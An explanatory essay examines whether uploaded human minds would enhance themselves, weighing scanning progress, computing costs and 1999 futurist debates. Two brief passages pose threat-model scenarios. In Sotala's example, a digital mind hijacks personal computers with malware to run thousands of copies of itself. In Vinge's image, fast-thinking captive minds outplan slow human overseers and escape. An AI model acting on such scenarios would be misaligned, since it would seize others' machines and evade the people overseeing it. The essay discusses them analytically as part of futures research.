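# Would uploaded minds enhance themselves?

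## What is an uploaded mind, and what would count as enhancing it?

Mind uploading is a hypothetical procedure for copying a person's brain into software that thinks and acts as that person did. The resulting program is called an upload, a "whole brain emulation" or an "em". Nobody has uploaded a human being, and neuroscientists dispute one company's claim to have uploaded a fly. Economists, philosophers and futurists have argued since the early 1990s about what uploads would do. They still disagree about whether uploads would quickly become far more capable than the people they came from, either through their own efforts or because whoever ran them enhanced them.

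In *Mind Uploading*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2014) describes several ways to upload a mind. In destructive uploading, technicians freeze a brain, record its neurons and their connections layer by layer, and load the record into a computer model. In gradual uploading, tiny devices enter a living brain, where each attaches itself to one neuron, learns to imitate it and then replaces it. A nondestructive scan would leave the brain intact, but Chalmers knew of no upcoming technology that could scan in enough detail. He thinks enhancement would probably follow uploading. He treats whether an upload would be conscious and whether it would be the same person as the original as separate questions, and defining an upload by how it thinks and acts doesn't answer either one.

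### Copying a program without understanding it

In *If Uploads Come First*, the economist Robin Hanson (1994) used a comparison with software to explain why people might be able to copy a mind before they know how minds work. A programmer who wants an old program on a new machine can write a new one that does the same job, which requires knowing how the job gets done. Or the programmer can port the old program, translating its code piece by piece into a form the new machine can run. Porting requires understanding only the language of the code, so someone who has never played chess can port a chess program.

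In the brain, the counterpart of the language is the behaviour of small units, which could be synapses, cells or clusters of cells. In Hanson's procedure, researchers first find a good enough model of how each kind of unit changes its state in response to its neighbours. They then take one particular brain apart and record every unit, its current state and its connections. A computer that runs all the unit models together should respond to the world as the original brain did, even if nobody knows which part of the model does the reasoning. Hanson argued that a suitable unit model must exist because ordinary physics and biochemistry are finite and local and because brains tolerate small disturbances, but he acknowledged that it might be hard to find.

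An upload made this way would be a working mind that its makers could not explain, which would limit how they could enhance it. Similarly, the owners of a ported program can run it on a faster machine or install it a thousand times without understanding its code, but they have to work out what the code does to improve its methods.

The comparison also distinguishes an upload from a good impersonation. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) uses "emulation" only for a model that reproduces the brain's internal causes at some chosen level of detail, and calls a model that merely matches the brain's outputs a "simulation". Its example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. The model could imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would probably invent an answer,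 whereas an emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

### How far the three requirements have come

According to Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, as summarized in *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, uploading requires a sufficiently detailed scan, a way to turn the scan into working models of brain cells, and computers able to run the result.

Scanning has made the most visible progress. In September 2026 the Janelia Research Campus, Google and their collaborators published a wiring map, or connectome, of the male fruit fly's brain and nerve cord. It covers more than 166,000 neurons, according to Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system*, and Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* calls it the largest brain map to date. The largest human sample mapped at the same resolution is about one cubic millimetre of cortex, less than a millionth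 of the brain, and 104 of its neurons have been fully checked, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. Cell models lag further behind, because a wiring map omits much of what determines how a neuron behaves, and no one has yet recorded more than 90 percent of any animal's neurons simultaneously at single-cell resolution. Computers are the smallest of the three obstacles. A team using the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku has simulated a mouse cortex of nearly ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses, as SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It’s Wildly Realistic* reports, though the team built it from databases of cell types and connections rather than copying any one mouse. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) names experimental data as the main barrier, ahead of hardware and algorithms.

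A map of a brain's connections leaves out much of what a simulation needs, as the fruit fly shows. In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems announced that it had uploaded a fly, with over 125,000 model neurons driving a simulated body, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. The brain model came from a 2024 paper by Philip Shiu and colleagues. *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* ("Can one run a brain from a map of its connections?"), published in the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука (2026), explains that the map supplied only the pattern of connections and the number of contacts. Every neuron got the same firing threshold and time constants because nobody can measure them cell by cell. Even so, when the modellers switched on the neurons that sense sugar, activity spread through the network to the motor neuron that extends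 the proboscis, as it does in a real fly. Tests on living flies supported some of the model's predictions and contradicted others.

That is a respectable scientific result, but it is far short of an upload. According to Phonandroid's *Le cerveau d'une mouche a-t-il vraiment été transféré dans un ordinateur ?* (2026), neuroscientists told The Verge that Eon's blog post contained too little to support its claim. The September map prompted a second wave of demonstrations, including a fly that seemed to play the video game Beat Saber. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) found that this fly made little use of what it saw and could handle only the track its maker had trained it on. He concluded that "we have not uploaded flies". When Zanichelli and colleagues rated existing brain models on ten dimensions, none scored well on all of them. One demanding dimension is plasticity, the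 capacity of connections to change with experience, without which an upload could hardly improve itself by study.

Estimates of when a human upload might arrive run to decades. A 2023 Wellcome Trust report estimated that proofreading a complete mouse connectome would cost $7 billion to $21 billion and that the whole project would take up to 17 years. Maximilian Schons, a co-author of the 2025 report, argues in Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* that new methods have cut this to about $100 million and five years, and he finds it plausible that a human brain will run on a computer within the next few decades. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* gives a similar timeline. Others doubt that uploading is possible at all. The physicist Richard Jones thinks it is out of reach because a faithful model would have to include individual molecules. Sandberg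 (2014), a leading researcher on how emulation might be achieved, concedes that it may not be feasible even in theory.

### What a mind in software could do

Hanson expected that if uploading worked, engineers would equip an upload's hardware to cheaply read out the brain's complete state and write it somewhere else. Most of the odd features of upload life follow from this ability.

A saved state is a backup. If an accident destroys the upload's body and computer, someone can install the latest copy in new hardware, and the upload loses only the experiences since the last save. An upload could travel over ordinary communication lines. Its computer could stop for any length of time and resume from the saved state without the upload noticing a gap. If someone copies the state to a second machine while the original keeps running, there are two minds that start out identical and then diverge.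 An experimenter could also run the same mind twice from the same starting point with one thing changed, which psychologists can't do with biological humans.

Uploading also makes thinking speed adjustable. An upload's *speed-up* is the ratio of its thinking speed to that of a biological brain, and *subjective time* is time as the upload experiences it. At a speed-up of 1,000, an upload experiences 1,000 subjective days in one calendar day. The speed-up anyone could afford depends on the price and power consumption of computers.

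### Four kinds of enhancement

People who write about "enhanced" uploads often have different things in mind, and the differences bear directly on how hard the enhancement would be.

The simplest enhancement is more speed. Hanson calculated that a human-shaped body seven millimetres tall could house a brain running about 260 times faster than usual on about 16 watts. This assumed the nanomechanical computers that some engineers then hoped for. A body that small also moves about 260 times faster, so the upload's movements would keep pace with its thoughts. It would live about 260 subjective years in a calendar year, with the same talents and blind spots.

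Another way to enhance uploaded minds is to run more copies that work together. Hanson's example is the "team family", a group of people who already collaborate well and are copied together, so each new team starts with the same working habits. This improves what the group can do without making any member cleverer. Hanson suspected that a large family of near-identical minds would do worse in trades that reward originality.

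Training and selection improve the typical upload without changing the design of the brain. One upload borrows money, spends years mastering a trade, and then makes copies that can start work at once, much as a software firm pays to develop a product once and sells it many times. Lenders would choose carefully whom to copy. Hanson thought that if copying were cheap compared with scanning new people, billions of copies of the first few dozen uploads might fill almost every kind of job.

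Modification is a change to the emulated brain itself. Hanson mentions crude forms, such as the software equivalent of a psychoactive drug, and ambitious ones, such as merging two copies into one mind or splitting off "partials", fragments of a mind that run separately. He expected the ambitious forms to wait until researchers understood the brain's large-scale organisation, and he wrote that the upload era would then be over, because his forecasts assume minds that are still recognisably human. Speed, copying and selection need little more than the knowledge that produced the upload in the first place. Modification, at least of the deliberate sort, needs the understanding that porting had allowed everyone to do without. (The line blurs if someone alters copies at random and keeps whichever ones improve.)

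Better tools do not belong on this list. A good computer helps a person accomplish more, and would do the same for an upload, but it doesn't give either of them a different mind.

### Weak and strong superhumanity

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) had already made a related distinction in *Technological Singularity*. He called a humanlike mind that only thinks faster "weakly superhuman" and a mind that is better in kind "strongly superhuman". He admitted that he could not say precisely what a strongly superhuman mind would be like, but as an analogy he asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed, would gain any human insight from a thousand years of living as a dog.

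Vinge applied the distinction to uploads five years later, in a September 1998 post to the Extropians mailing list, where futurists held much of the early discussion of uploading. He conceded that the most conservative form of uploading yields only weak superhumanity. People who underwent it would seem superhuman to outsiders, but they "would not become much greater within themselves", and even immortality would do no more for them than the original blueprint allowed. His 1993 essay gives a reason to think they would find this limit frustrating. He wrote that after a few thousand years, a mind of fixed capacity would resemble a repeating tape loop more than a person. An upload running at Hanson's speed-up of 260 would experience two thousand years in less than eight calendar years.

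Copies working together are harder to classify. Damien Sullivan, another participant in the 1998 debate, pointed out that no single person fully understands a Boeing 747, so companies already do things that no individual mind could. By that standard, a well-run team of uploads would be superhuman, but so are existing companies like Boeing. It seems more useful to reserve "strong" for changes inside a mind, which makes modification the main candidate.

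But the dog analogy is weaker than it looks, because a human mind, unlike a dog's, could use a thousand extra years to write things down, invent notations and study neuroscience. It could also spend some of that time working out how to modify itself. Weak superhumanity might then lead to the strong kind, and much of the disagreement about uploads is about how long that would take.

### Who controls the machine

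The *operator* of an upload is whoever controls the computer it runs on and can alter its code. This may be the upload itself, an employer or an owner, and Hanson gives examples of each. His contract lawyer is her own operator. When she is offered a free copy of herself, she asks whether the copy would find its life worth living on the wages it could earn, and she can refuse. An upload that depends on loans has less say, since investors decide which copies get hardware. The most extreme case is theft, where a single stolen copy could become millions of illicit ones, tortured into working as slaves. Hanson imagined cautious uploads living in physical bodies with skulls rigged to self-destruct if anyone broke in.

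An enhancement involves the same technical steps whoever performs it, but the risks differ greatly. An upload that alters its own brain risks its own mind, while an employer who alters a copy still has the original on file and loses some computing time if the experiment fails. So unless uploads control their own enhancement, their preferences are a poor guide to what would happen to them. Whoever has control at first may not keep it. Vinge asked his readers to imagine being held captive by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. The captives could plan for a year while about half a minute passed outside, and he did not expect the confinement to last.

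Whether uploaded minds would enhance themselves therefore involves three questions. The first is whether enhancement is possible, and if so, whether faster hardware and more copies would be enough or the brain itself would have to change. The second is how fast it would go, which depends on whether each improvement would speed up the next or the easy gains would soon run out. The third is whether the upload or its operator would want enhancement enough to pay for it and accept the risk.

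## How much would faster and cheaper computers achieve on their own?

An operator who has no idea how an upload thinks can still move it to a bigger computer. To see what the move would achieve, let *c* be the number of calculations per second that one emulated brain needs to keep pace with a biological one. Let *s* be the speed-up and *N* the number of copies running at once. The computing capacity *H* that they take up is then

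H = N × s × c

The formula assumes that running a brain twice as fast costs twice as much. Hanson (2012), in *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds*, thought this was roughly true up to about ten million times human speed.

If H rises tenfold, the operator can run ten copies instead of one, one copy ten times as fast, or five copies at twice the speed. Hanson gives the example of a firm of 341 people in which every boss has four subordinates. The top three levels hold 21 bosses, who spend much of their time in meetings with each other. The capacity that runs all 21 at ordinary speed could instead run one boss 21 times as fast, and that boss could coordinate the whole firm without most of those meetings. Hanson also suggests running retired uploads at a thousandth of their working speed, so that the capacity of one worker would support a thousand retirees.

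The operator could also spend the tenfold rise on a larger brain model, which means a larger c. Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, points out that brain size correlates with intelligence among rats, among humans and across species. He suggests that extra parallel capacity might work like a bigger working memory. But the correlation comes from brains that grew to their full size and formed their connections along the way. It doesn't tell anyone how to wire extra neurons into a finished adult brain, so the benefit of a larger model is unknown. (A more detailed model of the same brain also has a larger c, but the extra detail only makes the upload a more accurate copy.)

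### How much calculation one brain needs

Nobody knows how much biological detail an upload needs, so estimates of c differ enormously. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) estimated c separately for each level of detail by multiplying the number of parts in the model by the calculations each part needs per update and the number of updates per second. A coarse model might have 10¹³ connections between populations of neurons. With one calculation per connection and 100 updates per second, c is 10¹⁵ calculations per second.

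The table gives their estimates for six levels and the year they expected $1 million to buy enough computing power for each, if ordinary computers kept improving at their historical rate. The last column shows what a machine could run at 10²⁰ calculations per second, about the theoretical peak of the largest cluster that Zanichelli and colleagues describe.

| What the model represents | c (calculations per second) | Affordable for $1 million | What 10²⁰ per second would run |
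|---|---|---|---|
| Populations of neurons | 10¹⁵ | 2023 | 100,000 uploads at normal speed |
| Individual spiking neurons | 10¹⁸ | 2042 | 100 uploads at normal speed |
| Electrical activity within each neuron | 10²² | 2068 | one upload at 1/100 speed |
| Metabolites as well | 10²⁵ | 2087 | one upload at 1/100,000 speed |
| Locations of protein complexes | 10³⁰ | 2119 | one upload at a ten-billionth of normal speed |
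| Single molecules | 10⁴³ | 2201 | nothing useful |

The factors listed for spiking neurons multiply to 10¹⁹, but Sandberg and Bostrom claim only order-of-magnitude accuracy. According to AI Impacts (2015), the workshop participants thought 10¹⁸, 10²² and 10²⁵ the most plausible levels. That explains why Sotala gives 10¹⁸ to 10²⁵ as the likely range.

The top of this range is ten million times the bottom, which is about 23 doublings. If capacity doubles every two years, that takes about 47 years. So two people who agree about the future of computers but disagree about neurons could differ by half a century on when an upload becomes affordable.

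Better software could lower c without changing the mind. Most simulations update every neuron and synapse at fixed intervals, typically every 0.1 milliseconds. An event-driven simulation calculates only when a neuron fires, and Zanichelli and colleagues expect this to save a few orders of magnitude. Sandberg and Bostrom were less hopeful, because a neuron with 10,000 synapses whose neighbours fire once a second receives 10,000 signals a second. That is as many as there are 0.1-millisecond intervals, so the saving disappears. Zanichelli and colleagues acknowledge that the gains can shrink in large, densely connected networks.

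Simulating the brain in less detail could save even more computation. Sandberg and Bostrom's figure of 10²² assumes 10¹⁵ electrical compartments, or about 10,000 per neuron. Zanichelli and colleagues' "moderately complex" scenario uses only five per neuron, which is largely why they conclude that a single large existing cluster could run a human brain. They stress that five may be far too few.

### What current machines could run

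The supercomputer El Capitan performs about 1.74 × 10¹⁸ calculations per second. Zanichelli and colleagues give $600 million as a typical price for such a machine, so hardware for 10¹⁸ calculations per second cost about $345 million in 2024. That hardware could run one upload with spiking neurons at normal speed. If uploads need 10²² calculations per second, the hardware for one would cost more than $3 trillion.

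These prices also provide a check on the 2008 forecasts. Sandberg and Bostrom fitted one trend to ordinary computers and a steeper one to supercomputers. For 2024, the first trend implies a price of about $900 million for 10¹⁸ calculations per second, and the second about $5 million, though they warned that the second could be off by a factor of ten or more. The real price was much closer to the first. Sotala repeats the optimistic dates for what $1 million would buy, which are 2019 for 10¹⁸ calculations per second and 2044 for 10²⁵. Those dates look too early even on the steeper trend, because they seem to start from a 2008 supercomputer that cost about $100 million rather than $1 million.

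If the price per calculation halves every two years from the 2024 level, $1 million will buy 10¹⁸ calculations per second in about 2041, almost exactly the date the cautious trend gave. Prices could fall faster. Zanichelli and colleagues report that peak processor speed has tripled every two years, and if calculations per dollar grew at that rate, the date would move to the mid-2030s.

Clusters built for artificial intelligence offer much more raw capacity because they work with less precise numbers. The first version of xAI's Colossus, with 100,000 graphics chips, could in theory exceed 10²⁰ of these calculations per second. But real brain simulations run well below theoretical peaks. One team ran a human-scale model on 14,012 graphics chips, and each second of brain activity took between 65 and 119 seconds to compute, depending on how often the neurons fired. In the formula, N was 1 and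 s was about 1/100. Even if the work divided perfectly, reaching normal speed would have taken roughly 1 million to 1.7 million of the same chips. The model used some of the simplest simulated neurons available, and the team tuned it to match brain scans instead of copying anyone's connections.

Much of the shortfall comes from moving data. Memory bandwidth has improved by a factor of only 1.6 every two years, and the connections between chips by 1.4. At those rates, a ten-million-fold improvement would take about 69 years for memory and 96 years for the connections, compared with 29 years for processors. El Capitan calculates about 42,400 times as fast as a leading Japanese supercomputer of 2004 but has only 540 times as much memory. This imbalance badly hampers brain simulations because billions of neurons constantly exchange signals.

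The lower estimates of computing requirements also leave out the plasticity an upload would need to learn. Zanichelli and colleagues describe two scenarios in which an emulation of a human brain fits on an existing computing cluster. Neither includes long-term changes in synapses, so the emulation couldn't form new memories.

Energy adds to the cost. Sandberg and Bostrom cite a 2008 estimate that a machine performing 10¹⁸ calculations per second would draw tens of megawatts. A biological brain runs on about 20 watts, so even ten megawatts could power half a million brains. Specialised chips could narrow the gap. A study of climate modelling, a similarly heavy workload, found that custom chips could cut power use about a hundredfold and cost by a factor of 24 to 34.

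Sandberg and Bostrom also summarize a 2004 study of how far conventional chip technology could go, which concluded that one dollar could eventually pay for 5 to 8 trillion calculations per second for a year, including hardware and running costs. At that price, an upload needing 10¹⁸ calculations per second would cost $125,000 to $200,000 a year at normal speed, which a skilled professional might earn. One needing 10²² would cost well over a billion dollars a year. Cheaper computers would therefore lead to large numbers of fast uploads only if c is near the bottom of the range or something much better replaces conventional chips.

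### Hanson's seven-millimetre body

In 1994, Hanson described a tiny upload with a 16-watt brain that ran 260 times faster than normal. The design depended heavily on his choice of c. He assumed that a brain at normal speed needs 10¹⁵ instructions per second and 10¹⁵ bits of fast memory.

Shrinking a person 1.8 metres tall by a factor of 260 gives a body about 7 millimetres tall. The volume of the skull falls by a factor of 260³, or nearly 18 million, which leaves less than a tenth of a cubic millimetre for the brain. A computer of that size must carry out 260 × 10¹⁵, or 2.6 × 10¹⁷, instructions per second. Hanson took the size and energy needs of his components from Eric Drexler's designs for nanomechanical computers, which would calculate with molecule-sized moving parts. At 16 watts, each instruction uses about 6 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules. A machine that performs 10¹⁸ calculations per second on ten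 megawatts uses about 160,000 times as much energy per calculation, though instructions and calculations are only roughly comparable.

Sixteen watts is also a lot of heat for so small a body. Its skin would cover roughly 27 square millimetres, and if it could lose heat only by radiation, its temperature would settle at around 1,800 kelvin. Hanson wrote that such uploads "would glow like Tinkerbell in air" and might prefer to live underwater. Larger, slower bodies could run much cooler if they used reversible computers, which in principle waste far less energy.

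If c is 10¹⁸ instead of 10¹⁵, the same computer has a speed-up of 0.26, and the upload takes nearly four days to live through one subjective day. If c is 10²², a subjective day takes about 105 years. Keeping the 260-fold speed-up with a c of 10¹⁸ would take 16 kilowatts inside a skull smaller than a grain of sand. Hanson also considered keeping the brain in a fixed building and having it operate a body by remote control, which avoids this problem. The upload could then be fast without being small, as long as the signals didn't have far to travel.

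### Limits inside the machine

Extra processors speed up a task only if they can share the work. Sotala quotes Amdahl's law, which gives the speed gained from *n* processors when a fraction *f* of the work can run in parallel:

speed gained = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/n)

If 99 percent of a computation can run in parallel, a thousand processors make it about 91 times as fast, and no number of processors can make it more than 100 times as fast. Brain emulation is well suited to parallel processing because all the neurons can update simultaneously. But successive updates have to be computed in order, since each needs the result of the one before.

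This limits speed even for an operator with unlimited processors. A three-gigahertz chip runs three billion clock cycles a second. If a detailed brain model needs 10,000 updates per subjective second, the chip has 300,000 cycles for each update at normal speed, and 300 at a speed-up of 1,000. At a speed-up of 300,000 it has one cycle, far too few for an update. A detailed model on ordinary processors therefore could not reach Hanson's speed-up of ten million. Superconducting circuits, which Sandberg and Bostrom list as an alternative, can switch at hundreds of gigahertz, which would raise the limit perhaps a hundredfold.

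The distance between a computer's parts also limits how fast it can run an upload. Sandberg and Bostrom calculate that the fastest nerve fibres carry a signal across the brain in about one millisecond. Light covers 300 kilometres in that time, so the parts of a computer running an upload at normal speed can be up to 300 kilometres apart without adding delays. This distance shrinks in proportion to the speed-up, to 300 metres at a speed-up of 1,000 and 30 centimetres at a speed-up of a million.

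A fast upload therefore needs a compact computer, and compact computers are hard to cool. Spreading out the processors would make cooling easier but lengthen the delays. The 2004 chip study projected that heat would limit the largest conventional machines to somewhere between 10¹⁸ and 10²¹ calculations per second. Copies avoid this problem because each can run in a separate building, so an operator with plenty of capacity may find it much easier to raise N than s.

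The objection from chaos, if correct, would rule out any speed-up. In September 1998, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued on the Extropians mailing list that uploads on very fast nanocomputers would soon design still better ones. Bryan Moss (1998), in *Re: Singularity*, replied that chaos seems to play an important role in the brain and that conventional computers simulate chaotic systems badly, especially at higher speeds. Moss suggested that a brain might need a different kind of hardware, perhaps analogue, and that an upload running on it "might have to stay at the same speed as the rest of us".

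Sandberg and Bostrom accept that even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, and that any tiny error in a chaotic simulation grows until its course no longer matches the original's. But real brains are full of random noise and still think coherently. If the errors in the model are smaller than that noise, the upload will do something that the original person might equally well have done. That seems a good answer, because an upload doesn't have to predict exactly what its original would have thought. Running a digital simulation faster doesn't make it less accurate either, since the computer performs the same steps in the same order. Moss's objection could still hold if only analogue hardware will do. Such hardware might have a natural speed of its own, as the brain does, and a faster digital computer would then be no help.

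### Limits outside the machine and in the mind

Hanson observes that ordinary computers would seem slower to an upload that thinks quickly, and that communication delays would make the Earth feel bigger. By his figures, uploads running at 16 times human speed could hold a virtual meeting without noticeable delay only if they were within about 1,000 kilometres of each other. The limit falls to about 60 kilometres at 256 times human speed and to one metre at 16 million times. He expects uploads to gather in groups that run at the same speed, with the fastest at the centres of cities, where space would be expensive.

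Early uploads might not find high speeds worth paying for. Hanson points out that people learn most of a job by watching and working with colleagues, and at first most colleagues would be biological humans. An upload running 1,000 times faster than a human would wait more than 16 subjective hours for a reply that took such a colleague one minute. Factories and laboratories would also run at their usual pace. Speed would be worth the money sooner in mathematics or programming, where an upload can make progress without waiting for anyone, and more widely once whole communities of uploads worked at the same pace.

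Waiting could also harm the upload. Sandberg and Bostrom cite evidence that people deprived of sensation or movement develop intellectual and perceptual problems within a few days. A fast upload would need a simulated environment that runs as fast as it does. They estimate that a convincing one takes several hundred trillion calculations per second at normal speed. That is negligible if running the brain takes 10¹⁸ calculations per second, but a sizeable addition if it takes only 10¹⁵.

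Hanson suggested that after a few hundred or a few thousand subjective years, uploads might go mad in some unknown way or become less able to learn. Nobody has evidence either way, since no human has lived much beyond 120 years. If he is right, a faster upload would reach that limit sooner in calendar time. Its operator could restore a backup saved at a younger age, but the younger copy would have to learn everything since then from notes. Speed would still allow a great deal of work, but no single mind could keep accumulating skill indefinitely.

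### Which technology arrives last

The computing power available to the first upload depends on when someone works out how to make it. Scans, cell models and computers are improving at different rates, and Sandberg and Bostrom describe what would follow if each were the last to be ready.

If computing power is the last obstacle to uploading, researchers will already have the necessary scans and cell models. They will emulate larger and larger animals as capacity grows, so people will expect human uploads before they arrive. The first human uploads will each take up an entire expensive machine, leaving no capacity for extra copies, and may run slower than a biological brain.

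Computers powerful enough to run an upload may exist before anyone has an adequate model of brain cells or a way to read one from a scan. Suppose that knowledge arrives 20 years after a given sum could first buy enough capacity for one upload at normal speed. If capacity per dollar doubles every two years, the same sum will by then buy about a thousand times as much. The first upload could immediately run as a thousand copies or, where the limits on speed allow, a thousand times as fast. If capacity triples every two years, the factor is about 59,000. Sandberg and Bostrom warn that in this case relatively small projects, using relatively small computers, could progress rapidly from simple animals to humans and leave society little time to prepare. An operator could also use the surplus capacity, which Sotala calls a "hardware overhang", to test altered copies.

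The bottleneck might instead be the amount of scanning required. More microscopes would solve that, so the date would depend on how much governments or companies chose to spend.

In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom thought that computing power and money for scanning facilities were the most likely obstacles. Now that the main barrier is data about real brains, an overhang looks more likely than it did then, but its size still depends on c. In *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (2014), Sandberg simulated many histories with different assumptions about funding, scanning, neuroscience and the level of detail required. Uploads that arrived early tended to need only coarse models, while those that arrived late were more likely to have been delayed by a lack of computing power. A large overhang would therefore occur mainly if c is low.

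An example from Sotala shows how much depends on the computing power a mind needs. He estimates that a digital mind with the skills of the best malware writers could take over enough personal computers, each a hundred times as powerful as those of 2012, to run 12,000 copies of itself. He assumes the mind needs only 10¹³ calculations per second, which might be enough for an artificial mind designed for efficiency. If an upload needs 10¹⁸, the same computers would provide only about an eighth of the capacity required to run one copy at normal speed.

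Sotala concludes that the faster hardware improves, the more abruptly digital minds could gain an advantage over biological humans. He also thinks a pause in hardware progress would give no lasting security, because a later breakthrough could upset a balance that had held for years. The physical limits are remote. He cites a calculation that a one-kilogram computer made of ordinary matter could perform up to 10⁴⁰ operations per second. But he thinks two conditions will decide how far digital minds surpass humans, the hardware and how easily someone can understand and modify the minds themselves.

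## Could anyone redesign an emulated brain to think better?

Better hardware can run an upload faster or run more copies of it, but improving how it thinks requires changing the emulated brain. The first operators may not know where to start, because they can upload a brain without learning how its parts produce thought, much as a programmer can port a program without learning how it works.

Running a brain on a computer doesn't explain how it works either. As The New Atlantis, a journal about technology and society, points out, a low-level simulation of a complex system is just as hard to understand as the system itself. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied the standard methods of neuroscience to a simulated 1970s chip running three video games. The chip had about 3,500 transistors, while the human brain has about 86 billion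 neurons. When they disabled transistors one at a time, they found some that stopped only one of the games when disabled. The chip has no part specifically for Donkey Kong, but a neuroscientist might conclude from this result that it does. Jonas and Kording could record everything in the chip and change anything, and the methods still failed to show how it processes information.

This problem assumes that people will be able to make uploads without understanding brains. The essay *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering* doubts that they will. If that is right, the first human upload will come later, but its makers will already know a good deal about how it works. If uploads do come first, researchers could still learn how they work afterwards. Asimov Press' essay on emulation describes brain models as tools that would let researchers test hypotheses quickly.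 So the disagreement is mostly about how long it would take to learn enough, and how much anyone could do in the meantime.

### The exchange of March 1999

Two futurists, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Billy Brown, argued over this question on a mailing list on 26 March 1999. Yudkowsky, later known for his writing on the dangers of artificial intelligence, had worried that the first enhanced human might run amok. In *Yudkowsky's AI (again)*, Brown (1999) asked why anyone should worry about a human upload.

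Brown described the brain as a huge mass of interconnected neural networks, perhaps with some step-by-step reasoning running on top. He thought that one person working alone could not improve it very much, and that many other people would have uploaded by the time an upload finished "his first primitive neurohack". He contrasted this with an artificial mind that had a built-in talent for programming and a design that a person could understand with a reasonable amount of thought. He expected a mind without that simplicity to improve along a much flatter, though still exponential, curve.

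Sandberg agreed within two hours, citing social reasons. He wrote that technology doesn't necessarily advance in jumps, and that if one person has a piece of knowledge, others probably have it or are close behind.

In his reply, *>H: Upgrading*, Yudkowsky (1999) was even more pessimistic than Brown about reading the brain's low-level code. He compared it to looking for the spirit of a painting one pixel at a time, and thought nobody could do it without a new mental faculty built for the purpose. But he thought an upload could make progress without reading most of the code.

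Yudkowsky's plan was to study the signals that pass between the brain's specialised regions, or modules. He hoped that these signals would have a simpler format than the workings of the modules themselves. Someone who could read them could further process a module's output, connect an entirely new module, or replace an old one. The first new module would be for understanding neurons. Yudkowsky suggested making it by reprogramming the visual cortex, which scientists understand relatively well, to model neurons instead of light. The upload would use this module to look for others that work by searching through possibilities, and give them more computing power. He would keep backups and operate on a duplicate rather than on himself.

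He also disputed that others would soon join the upload. Brains use a lot of memory relative to their processing power, while computers have processing power to spare, so a computer with enough memory for an upload would run it very fast, at days or even years per second. The upload could do a great deal of work before any others joined it.

Brown answered that he wasn't especially afraid of an uploaded human who ran faster, because speed "doesn't make him smarter". He thought too much speed would drive the upload mad from isolation or lack of sensation. The upload might do the work of ten or even a hundred people, but he didn't think that was enough to endanger humanity. Even a network of a few hundred artificial neurons was hard to understand, and he couldn't imagine one person making headway on a whole brain. He still expected there to be many uploads before any of them could start a cycle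 of self-improvement.

Yudkowsky's speeds look too high for anything like present hardware, though he did expect uploading to need exotic hardware. A day per second is a speed-up of 86,400, which would leave an ordinary processor three or four clock cycles for each update of a detailed brain model. But a much smaller speed-up would still undermine Brown's argument. If the second upload arrives six months after the first, and the first runs 1,000 times faster than a human, the first has 500 subjective years to itself instead of the six months it would have at normal speed. Whether a second upload exists by the time the first finishes its first modification therefore depends largely on whether there is a hardware overhang.

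Brown's reply leaves open whether a fast mind could work out how to improve itself. His estimate of a hundred people's work sounds small compared with the tens of thousands of neuroscientists alive today, but none of them can inspect and alter a whole working human brain.

Brown also expected the research to start long before uploading. In a July 1999 message, he advised people to concentrate on neural interfaces and add-ons for biological brains, which would bring the first gains in intelligence sooner. The following February, he described an upload as an artificial intelligence written in "messy legacy code". He thought self-enhancement would become easier as people replaced chunks of simulated neurons with something more manageable. By then his position was fairly close to Yudkowsky's, although he still expected many uploads to take part.

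### Hanson's case for small changes only

Hanson's book about a society of uploads, *The Age of Em* (2016), is closer to Brown's first message. He assumes that people will still understand complex brains poorly, so they can make only "a limited set of tweaks" to an upload and cannot usefully reorganise it. In the book's introduction, he predicts that almost all uploads will stay near the range of human variation, although most will be copies of extremely capable people.

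Hanson argues that improvements to the brain's design are hard to find, but he writes in the same chapters that this design is nowhere near the limits of what matter and energy allow. He expects minds to approach those limits in the very long run, perhaps over millions of years.

Hanson explained why in *Critical take on The Age of Em* (2016), a mailing-list exchange with Rafal Smigrodzki. He compared scanned brains to dozens of old financial programs that do similar jobs. The programs are all "spaghetti code", so tangled that a change in one place has effects in many others. Only their object code is available, which is the raw instructions that the machine executes, without the programmers' comments or names for things. Hanson thinks it would be very hard to extract from these programs a clean, general one that does the same job, and similarly hard to extract a generic mind from scanned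 brains.

Ageing makes the problem worse. Programmers speak of "software rot" when years of patches make a program harder to change. Hanson says that reorganising the code is difficult and has had limited success. He expects something similar to make old uploads inflexible and force them to retire within a few subjective centuries.

Smigrodzki thought the comparison was misleading. Whole scientific disciplines study the brain, and they will have advanced enormously by the time uploads exist. A brain also organises itself by applying general principles to its experience. He believed that these principles take up far less information than the memories they produce, so an engineer would need to learn relatively few of them. He also argued that brains are modular. A brain-machine interface with a few hundred electrodes and some software can move a limb while bypassing the cerebellum and the spinal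 cord. The operator of an upload would have access to the state of every cell and should be able to do much more, perhaps even clearing out the accumulated mess while protecting treasured memories.

Hanson replied that statistical analysis programs also learn from data, and that old ones are just as hard to untangle. He said nobody knows whether the brain depends on only a few principles or also needs many other details, or whether all its parts use the same "language". The electrodes are only one example, which is not enough to show that a brain is more modular than ordinary software.

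Hanson has the stronger argument on this last point. The interface reads a movement that the brain has already planned, so it shows that people can use one of the brain's outputs without understanding how the brain produced it. This partly supports Yudkowsky's idea of working on interfaces. But a prosthetic connection to a limb is usually slower and clumsier than a healthy one, and moving an arm is very different from improving someone's judgement.

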